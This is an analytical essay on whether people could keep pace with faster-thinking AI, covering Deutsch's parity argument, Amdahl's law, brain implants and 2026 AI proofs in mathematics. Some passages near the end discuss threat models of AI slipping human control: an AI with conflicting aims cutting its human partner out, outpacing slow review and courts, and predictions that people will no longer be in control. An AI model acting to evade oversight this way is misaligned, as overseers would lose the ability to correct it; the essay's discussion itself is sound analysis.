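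Deutsch's argument also concerns what is possible in principle, while competition depends on time. He told Patel that many travelling-salesman problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve, so he accepts that limited speed can put things out of reach in practice. If an AGI and a person were equal in every way except that the AGI thought a hundred times as fast, a theory that took the AGI a month would take the person more than eight years. In a war or a race for a patent, a result that arrives eight years late may be worth nothing. Deutsch answers that technology can equalize speed and memory, but this helps only if people get that technology in time.

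People already differ greatly in what they produce, although Deutsch thinks they can all understand the same things. Patel asked him whether someone who can't add up a bank deposit slip could have created the theory of quantum computing. In one American survey, 21 to 24% of adults were at that level of literacy. Deutsch said a problem so common can't be due to hardware, so it must lie in people's culture and in what they want to learn. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait the twins share, without knowing what it is. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker cites four methods of separating the effects of genes and upbringing, and says genes explain some of the variation in practically every measurable psychological trait.

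The evidence favors Patel and Pinker on what causes differences in output, but a competition depends on the output itself. Some people produce far more new ideas per year than others, and so do some societies, as Deutsch's example of Athens shows. If people who can all understand the same things differ this much, universality doesn't guarantee that they could keep up with an AGI. These differences also do little to support the case for speed, since Newton's neurons presumably fired no faster than anyone else's.

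### Winning without explanations

An AI might also outcompete people without creating any explanations. Deutsch accepts that AI is better than people at maximizing a set objective, and he told TNO that this is because people are fundamentally disobedient. MIRI's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned without human games and was far better than any person within three days of playing itself. The rules of Go never change, and a program can play itself as fast as its hardware allows, so in this case more speed led directly to more skill.

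Patel asked whether a program trained on financial history could make its owner a trillion dollars. Deutsch thought this approach could work in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. He allowed that a trading program might make a fortune from deals too complicated for anyone else to find, but he credited the person who had the idea for the program. That may be fair, but such a program would still make its owner rich.

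Real contests include both problems that need new explanations and problems that don't. Routing supplies has fairly stable rules and a clear score, so a fast optimizer could win at it without any new explanation. A creative opponent can sometimes change the contest with a new idea, as physicists did when they found a use for uranium, but that takes time, and the opponent may lose first.

### Waiting for the world

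In Walker's dialogue, Pinker pointed out that nobody can deduce the facts of the world by thought alone. Even a superb mind has to investigate, and the world limits how fast it can do so. To learn whether a treatment works, for example, someone has to run a clinical trial. He therefore thought a runaway AI that knows everything was a remote prospect. Deutsch agreed. He said people expect runaway improvement because they imagine an AI upgrading its own hardware, but that would require science, and the experiments would take time "no matter how fast it thinks". He called the runaway one of the least plausible parts of the stories about AI doom.

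His reasoning applies better to hardware than to software. An AI can also improve its programs and test them on the computers it already has. These tests take time too, but faster computers shorten them.

Progress in Deutsch's own field, quantum computing, also had to wait for an idea. He published the first full account of a universal quantum computer in 1985. He told Patel that physicists could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s if theoretical physics hadn't grown rigid from the 1920s on. If he is right, the theory came fifty years late for lack of thought. It is less clear whether faster thinkers would have found it sooner, because he blames the culture of the field, and they might have followed the same habits at higher speed.

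In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, *Wired*'s founding editor Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, which neglects the need for experiments. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how proteins fold a few hours later. It then orders proteins from several laboratories, and two days later the proteins assemble themselves into a device that builds better devices. Kelly imagines such an AI arriving on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything written about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Scientists can run a simulated cell as fast as they like, but they still have to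 check it against real cells, whose metabolism won't speed up.

This is a strong objection to a timetable of days. But Kelly claims more than he shows when he writes that physicists a thousand times as smart would learn nothing new without a particle collider. They might find something in old data that everyone else had missed, or design a cheaper experiment. He also concedes that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions no person would ask. Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* summarizes a later essay in which Kelly calls the inevitable rise of superhuman AI a myth. His 2008 argument doesn't depend on that claim, since it accepts that such an AI could well emerge by 2045.

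François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, generalized the objection in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Improving the brain alone is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory, because another part becomes the bottleneck. He also wrote that scientific progress is roughly linear. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he had said the same of his own field and every other field he knew. This claim is an impression and depends on how one measures progress.

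Yudkowsky answered the 2017 essay passage by passage. He agreed that scientific progress had recently looked linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow down a single unified AI. His best point is that a learner's need for some experience of the world doesn't imply that it needs a lot, or that getting it must take thirty years rather than three days. He also observed that people deliberately work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing when it ran short of particular inputs.

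The two men disagree less than their titles suggest. Chollet says in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet* that one can "absolutely accelerate" any problem-solving process and that self-improvement is real, though typically not explosive. His lab, Ndea, aims to build inventive AI that would speed up science, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. But he rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is the core of what the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calls the singularity hypothesis.

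Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about how much faster thinking would help. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might be fifty times as fast, partly because the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. By Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold gain would mean that only about 2% of the original work did not speed up. If Chollet is right, almost none of it would speed up. Neither based his view on a measurement of how researchers' time divides between thinking and waiting.

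## Whether people could use the same technology to keep up

Even if Yudkowsky is right that faster thinkers would make progress much sooner, people would fall behind only if they couldn't speed up as well. Deutsch thinks they could. He told Patel that once somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use "that very computer or that very technology" to think just as fast.

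### The parity argument

His argument has three stated premises:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can in principle run any program an AGI can.
2. The only hardware limits on a brain are therefore its speed and its memory.
3. Technology that relieves those limits for an AGI will also relieve them for people.

It follows that an AGI can't have a hardware advantage that people would be unable to match. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch says it is "a fallacy" to think AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. He points out that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

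A notebook holds far more than anyone can remember, and a calculator does an afternoon's arithmetic in an instant, but neither speeds up the rest of a person's thinking. An engineer with a calculator a thousand times as fast would still take just as long to decide what to calculate.

To speed up that part, the technology would have to do some of the brain's own work. In an example Deutsch gave Patel, someone is born without whatever piece of brain people need for love or mathematical insight. That piece would have exchanged electrical signals and chemicals with its neighbors, so a device could do the same job by computing which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. The device might run much faster than brain tissue, but the neurons around it would still work at their old pace. To speed up the whole person, engineers would have to replace most of the brain or run a model of it on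 a computer. If thinking is computation, physics doesn't seem to rule this out, so the third premise is plausible as a claim about what is possible.

To show that people could keep up, the argument also needs a fourth premise: that people get the technology at about the same time as AGIs, and at about the same cost. Deutsch doesn't defend this premise. If people got the technology five years late, an AGI running at fifty times human speed would have done 250 years of thinking in the meantime, and one running at a thousand times human speed would have done 5,000.

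Patel doubted that the speed and memory of human brains could be "arbitrarily and easily expanded", but he set the point aside to ask about software first. I think "easily" is the important word, because Deutsch's premises show at most that the expansion is possible.

Deutsch comes closest to giving a date when he says in his essay that digital immortality is on the horizon for people, "perhaps sooner than AGI". A person who already existed as software could move to a faster computer as easily as an AGI could, and the delay would disappear. But he gives no reason to expect digital immortality to come first.

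There are several reasons to expect that people could not keep up. An operator can move an AGI to a new chip on the day it arrives, while a person with hardware in the skull needs surgery to upgrade. Vance's magazine story *The Merge* describes the first operation by Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016 to make brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it). In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew threads of electrodes into his motor cortex. Vance observes that the first implant is by definition the worst one the company will ever make. Each upgrade to a better model would presumably require another operation.

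Musk expects healthy people to wait for Neuralink's implants. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company would begin by treating damaged neurons and might consider augmenting other people once thousands of patients had used the implants for years and the risks had proved low. An AGI might shorten the wait by helping with the research, but patients would still need to use the implants for years first.

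Cost is a separate problem, since AGIs and augmented people would compete for the same chips. Deutsch notes that an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions, including the hardware, with the copy, which makes copying expensive. The same chips could be used to augment a person instead, but if they do more useful work running an AGI, a company has a commercial reason to buy them for the AGI.

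### Widening the channel

Musk sees the slow connection between brain and machine as the problem. In an interview with Chinese state television in September 2026, he said that even a friendly AI that was willing to serve people would find communicating with them far too slow. He put human bandwidth at 100 bits a second at best, while computers exchange trillions, according to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a business-news report from the Chinese outlet 每经网. Without a faster connection, he said, an AI dealing with a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He had used the same comparison two years earlier, when he told an interviewer that AI would get "bored" waiting for people (reported in English by Fortune).

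His figures differ by a factor of ten billion, but they describe the speed of the connection, and a faster connection helps only as much as the old one was holding thought back. If people think at 10 words a second, the figure in the AI 2027 chart, and speak at 2.5, then a connection that kept up with their thoughts would make them at most four times as fast. If thought carries only 10 bits a second, the lowest of the estimates, then a connection of 100 bits a second is already ten times faster than it needs to be. Similarly, novels take months to write, even though someone who types 100 words a minute could type out a 40,000-word novel in under seven hours.

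Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence*, mostly about information going into the brain. The retina can send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain has a large, specialized visual system to interpret them. Sending in more data would do little to speed up thought unless the rest of the brain improved to match. He concluded that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the skull, at far less risk and expense.

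This seems right about reading and looking things up. The argument is weaker for output, because people have no output channel with the retina's capacity. A designer who can picture a shape exactly may spend an hour drawing it, and an implant that could read the picture would save most of that hour. No present device comes close to doing this. Musk concedes that today's implants fall far short of the connection he has in mind, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a second Chinese report of the interview.

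Musk also claims that anything that speeds up human communication will improve alignment, meaning how well an AI's aims match what people want. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, collects arguments on both sides. One argument for implants is that they might let people follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and spot a bad plan early. One argument against them is that they would only let people do faster what they can already do at a keyboard, so if no way of interacting with an AI makes it safe, faster interaction won't either. Another is that an implant that makes supervisors twice as fast gives them a fixed advantage, which disappears the next time the AI's speed doubles.

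### Merging, or making people smarter first

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI rather than compete with it. "It won't be us versus AI", he said in an interview with the podcast network TWiT. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that he expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. He says human intelligence will have expanded a millionfold by 2045. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a company whose planned interface involves snorting nanoparticles, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the ultimate aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain.

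Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants a merger for a different reason. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. The alternative he saw was for people to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He thought a merger was probably the best case and that it had already begun, with phones and social media feeds.

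Altman's version of the merge needn't make people think faster. He allowed that it could mean electrodes in the brain, or that people might just become very close friends with a chatbot. The friendship might reduce conflict, but it wouldn't speed up the person's thinking. Altman has since pursued the electrodes, or something like them. He co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI would help fund it. Merge Labs wants to develop interfaces with much higher bandwidth, and OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research. Merge Labs raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026).

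Yudkowsky wants people to become more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He said in a 2023 interview that a sane world would shut down AI development, except for AI that does only biology and hasn't learned from internet text, and work on enhancing human intelligence. Smarter people would then have a better chance of working out how to make a superintelligence safe. He considered this a desperate long shot and doubted there would be time for genetic engineering.

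This plan requires a worldwide halt to AI development that lasts as long as the augmentation takes, which is also a demanding condition. Augmentation could then take decades, so the plan doesn't need Deutsch's fourth premise, the one about timing. Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to agree to a halt. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process probably couldn't be stopped. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that superintelligent AI was inevitable and that there was no point in trying to slow it down, as Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports. If they are right, the timing premise matters again. Augmentation without a halt could even make things worse because, as niplav notes, the people building more capable AI could use it too.

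### A slow part in a fast system

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon asked what a slow brain would be doing amid fast machinery. Amdahl's law partly answers this question. If a person sharing a job with an AI has to do one tenth of the thinking at ordinary human speed, the pair can be at most ten times as fast as the person alone, however fast the AI becomes. The table assumes that each waits for the other to finish.

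| Share of the thinking the person does | Pair's speed with a 50× AI | Pair's speed with a 1,000× AI | Lead of the 1,000× AI working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times human speed | 2 times | 500 to 1 |
| One tenth | 8.5 times | 9.9 times | 101 to 1 |
| One hundredth | 34 times | 91 times | 11 to 1 |
| None | 50 times | 1,000 times | None |

The same arithmetic is the best argument for augmentation. In the second row, doubling the speed of the thousandfold AI raises the pair's speed only from 9.9 to just under 10, while doubling the person's speed raises it to nearly 20. As long as the person has work that the AI can't do, speeding up the person helps far more than speeding up the AI.

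Once the AI can do that work as well, the commercial reason to keep the person disappears. While an AI is worse than people at a task, the AI limits a joint team. Once it is no longer worse, niplav writes, "the bottleneck is going to be the humans", and a team that includes people could lose to AI working alone. People would hold the team back because they are slower, and also because somebody may have to translate the AI's unfamiliar concepts into ones that people can use. An AI whose aims conflicted with its partner's would have a further reason to cut the partner out.

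If Kurzweil's millionfold expansion refers to speed, the brain could do no more than a millionth of an augmented person's thinking. The person would finish eight hours' worth of unaided thought in about three hundredths of a second, and the brain could contribute only what it can think in that time. In an older interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil accepted something close to this when he said that the non-biological part of our intelligence "will predominate".

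If a person does none of the thinking, it is unclear in what sense the person has kept pace. Deutsch could answer that a mind is a program, whether it runs on neurons or chips. That works if the chips run the person's own mind. If they run a separate AGI connected to the brain, the person has a brilliant colleague but still thinks at the old speed. Bostrom raised the same difficulty about implants. To speed up thought itself, an implant would have to do the work of almost the whole brain, which would make it an AGI, and an AGI doesn't need to be implanted.

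A person might at least come to understand what a faster machine discovers. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that carrying out the machine's operations wouldn't be enough for understanding. But people can often follow a proof in far less time than it took to find.

### What keeping pace could mean

In the most demanding sense, keeping up means that a person can do whatever an AGI can in the same time. Deutsch and Kurzweil both expect this. Whether it happens depends on the fourth premise and on how many people get the technology. If only a few thousand do, they keep pace and everyone else falls behind both the AGIs and the augmented people. Augmentation also might not stay voluntary. Bloomberg reports that Silicon Valley investors anticipate AI so advanced that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains to take advantage of it.

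People might instead aim only to oversee AI, understanding enough of what it does to stop or redirect it. They don't have to match its speed if it waits for them, but waiting slows it considerably. An AI running at fifty times human speed does a 40-hour week of work in 48 minutes. If it then stops for an hour while a person reviews the result, its overall speed falls to about 22 times human speed. A competitor who skips the review goes more than twice as fast. Musk's faster channel would help if it shortened the review, though most of a careful review is presumably thinking.

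Oversight can also come from institutions. Deutsch thinks courts could fine a criminal AGI and so reduce its access to physical resources, much as they do with people. But a year-long trial would give an AGI running at fifty times human speed the equivalent of fifty years to prepare its next move. Musk has proposed that rival laboratories review each other's most advanced models, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). But in the same interview he said that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people would no longer be in control in ten. He expects augmentation to take off in that same decade.

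Finally, keeping pace could mean having a share in the outcome, so that people live well on what AI produces whether or not they understand it. This wouldn't require augmentation. Musk predicts an age of abundance within ten years, with a "universal high income" that governments could pay for by printing money, because robots would push prices down. Advanced Television reports that he also told The Economist he took SpaceX public partly so that ordinary people could own some of it. Deutsch's hopes also rest partly on a share, since he wants AGIs to have full human rights and the same membership in society as everyone else. A pensioner can live comfortably on dividends from a company whose products she doesn't understand, provided that someone enforces her claim to them. If Musk is right that AI will be in control by 2036, people will depend on AI to enforce such claims.

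## Whether present AI systems create new knowledge

How hard it would be for people to keep pace with AI depends on whether AI can create its own explanations as well as think fast. Some evidence on this came in 2026, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

### What would count against "only search"

Blind search can't explain the recent results of AI systems. If a proof needs 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible routes. OpenAI's largest published effort on a single problem produced about 10¹¹ tokens, so a system that succeeds with that many must be very good at guessing where to look. In a loose sense every discovery is a search, since the right proof is always among the possible ones. A critic can say after any AI success that the system merely searched faster than people do, but that claim is meaningful only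 if some result could count against it.

A better version of the claim is that the guesses come from people. A language model learns from mathematics written by people which moves are promising, and recombines them. Human mathematicians learn from the same literature, though, so the critic has to name a result that recombination wouldn't produce. A follower of Deutsch could accept at least three such results. Experts might find a new concept in an AI's work and adopt it in their own work. An AI's explanation might solve problems other than the one it was made for, a property Deutsch calls *reach*. Or a system might choose a problem nobody had given it and show why it was worth solving.

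Proof software can't settle whether present AI systems create new knowledge. Many recent results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant. Even then, the proof may contain no new idea, and a very good idea may appear in a proof that fails the check because of a gap.

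Originality is harder to judge than correctness. In an experiment called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems research questions and kept their own answers encrypted until the systems had replied. When experts began to examine the results, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent."

People can also mistake a literature search for a discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed, according to a report reposted on SoylentNews.

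### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a blow-up. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and a shrinking vortex spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

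According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people chose the problem and steered the work. On September 1, OpenAI staff heard rumors that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set their model to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents surprised the staff by finding a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result and passed useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

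The work on Navier–Stokes involved a great deal of search. It used about 130 billion output tokens, or nearly 100 billion words. A person thinking 10 words a second, the AI 2027 figure for human thought, would need about 300 years without sleep to get through that many. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Genewein and colleagues use this run as an example of what anyone might be able to launch for a few dollars if costs keep falling.

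Much of the central idea came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a blow-up from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. The prize problem requires the force driving the fluid to be smooth. Their force was smooth in each layer but could stop being smooth when they combined the layers. According to Quanta Magazine, the AI appears to have supplied the missing step of keeping the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

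The missing step was hard, and the AI's solution may contain a new idea, but mathematicians have had trouble finding out whether it does. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

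In Deutsch's terms, such a proof shows that something is true without yet explaining why. But a badly written proof can still contain an explanation. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using several AI models. He called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but they planned to turn their result into a more elegant paper.

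Buckmaster also questioned where OpenAI's ideas came from. He had put all his drafts into an OpenAI product and, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, says he got no answer when he asked about training on them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If that happened, some of the creativity may have come from the pair.

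The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, and its rules call for a long review, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. OpenAI isn't claiming the prize.

### An idea that others used

An earlier and much shorter proof is better evidence of a new idea. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof by an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within a few days.

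This comes close to meeting two of the standards above, since others took up the approach and it extended beyond its original problem. The branch of mathematics already existed, so the model added a connection, not a new concept, but a person who made the same connection would get credit for creativity. OpenAI's staff had again supplied the problem while evaluating the model.

OpenAI's next batch of results is weaker evidence. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from August, which the company at first said solved problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. After spending days reading the nearly 250-page paper, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Claims of originality made on the day of an announcement therefore deserve little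 weight, even when the proofs are correct.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which it gave a model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Without that data, outsiders can't tell how the problems the model can solve differ from those it can't.

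Most of these results took far less search than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI also hasn't released the prompts, so outsiders can't see how much they helped the model.

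Lean had checked 127 of the solved problems when the manuscripts came out. The following week, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported 300 formalized results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had been formalized. The two later figures agree if each manuscript counts as one result, which would leave more than 400 without a formal check.

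OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs, according to Retraction Watch. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only mistakes found so far. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

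Expert review has barely begun. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and considered seven relevant. Lean had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favorite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

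The most striking claim in the manuscripts is a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the edge of the strip in which they could lie. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who did this would win an "instant Fields Medal", the highest honor in mathematics. It is less clear how much the model did alone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the work on the zeros was an exception to OpenAI's fixed procedure and that people edited the write-up for readability.

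The model may also have chosen some of the problems in the manuscripts itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested this because some questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about it, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, this would matter a great deal to Deutsch's argument. But it would also matter whether the model had a good reason for preferring these questions, since a model can produce thousands of them.

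### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

The research organization Epoch AI has run a much smaller test that is easier to interpret. For *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his website as the most significant and difficult. One of them, which the set splits into three conjectures, asks how many colors are needed to color a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean without internet access.

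GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more.

| Problem on Bloom's list | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
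| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, which would be unlikely if its search had just been lucky. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems all failed. Astra could therefore solve a few of these problems reliably but made no visible progress on most. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

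The test probably understates what the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. The unit-distance disproof was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, 2026, and attributes many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release. All 68 were still open in August, and none of the models Epoch has tested had a published training cutoff later than June, so Astra is unlikely to have copied its five solutions from known answers. Lean confirms that the five are correct, but Epoch left mathematicians to judge whether they contain new ideas.

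### Creativity by degrees, or people at both ends

These mathematical results may mean that AI has become creative by degrees. Within a year, OpenAI's models went from finding forgotten papers to making a connection that others used, and then to completing a proof that specialists had left unfinished. This is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's account of universal explainers, which suggests that a mind either is one or isn't. He could answer that each result came from a tool with no understanding, and that tools can improve indefinitely without becoming minds. But he would then need to explain which part of the unit-distance disproof would have required creativity from a person but didn't from a machine.

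The other reading is that people still supply the problems and judge the answers. In September, 28 Fields Medal winners published a letter warning that AI companies' use of open problems to test their models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor at Quanta Magazine, makes a similar point in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). She says that mathematicians pose a problem largely for the tools and new questions they find while struggling with it, and that AI models "just skip to the end".

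The point that people choose the problems and judge the results describes current practice well, but it is weaker as an argument about what AI can do. OpenAI's staff chose the Millennium problems to measure their model, which doesn't show that the model couldn't have chosen problems itself. Doctoral students often get their first problem from a supervisor, and people don't take this as evidence that the students can't think. Lean also now does much of the checking for correctness. People still decide which results matter, and no published case shows an AI doing that well enough for experts to rely on its judgment.

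Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for thinking. His 2019 essay notes that Turing's test, in which a judge talks to a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a machine, needs a judge who can think. He also sees no reason to believe that a program is closer to being a person if it fools the judge for longer. Using adoption by experts as a test has a similar weakness, because it depends on human judges and what they happen to find interesting. A critic can also always trace a new idea to something in the training data, because every idea resembles some earlier one. Popper distrusted theories that could be made to fit any result, so a Deutschian who rejects every possible test is open to the same criticism.

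Better evidence could remove some of the doubt. OpenAI could release its prompts, its failures and the model itself. The independent mathematicians who advised it on the October release have asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on text written before a major discovery and see whether it made the discovery itself. The experimenters would have to avoid telling the model which problem to work on, because part of the difficulty in 1900 was knowing that uranium was worth thinking about.

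## How much of discovery waits for experiments, computing power and people

By Amdahl's law, the gain from faster thinking depends on how much of a field's work is thinking. That share is high in mathematics, where OpenAI's system needed about 105 hours to prove and check the Navier–Stokes result, and low in drug development, where researchers have to wait for patients.

### Thinking's share of the work

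Research spending is one possible guide to how much of discovery is thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites American data in which labor makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. If thinking also took 70% of the time, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up from faster thinking at about 3.3 times. But salaries also pay for laboratory work, and waiting for a result may cost very little, so thinking's share of the time could be quite different from labor's share of spending.

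According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If the gap between coding and releases arose only because the other steps didn't speed up (Amdahl's law), coding would be about 36% of the work behind a release, and even infinitely fast coding would multiply releases by only 1.6. The limit for faster thinking as a whole would be higher, because deciding what to build and reviewing the code also take thinking.

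The slow steps are easier to see in drug development. Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, notes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that making a compound takes days to weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. If such steps fill eight years of a ten-year program, thinking makes up at most a fifth of it.

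The shares in this table are rough estimates. The wide range for AI research runs from an even split to Yudkowsky's guess, which implied that about 98% of the work would speed up.

| Field | What the work waits for | Share that is thinking | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking, and human readers | 95–99% | 20–100 times |
| Software | Test runs, approvals, users' reactions | 80–90% | 5–10 times |
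| AI research | Training runs and other experiments | 50–98% | 2–50 times |
| Drug development | Synthesis, safety tests, trials, approval | 10–20% | 1.1–1.25 times |

The figure for mathematics assumes that the job ends with a checked proof. If the job ends when mathematicians understand the proof, and that takes them a year, then finding and checking the Navier–Stokes proof ten times as fast would have shortened the whole job by about four days.

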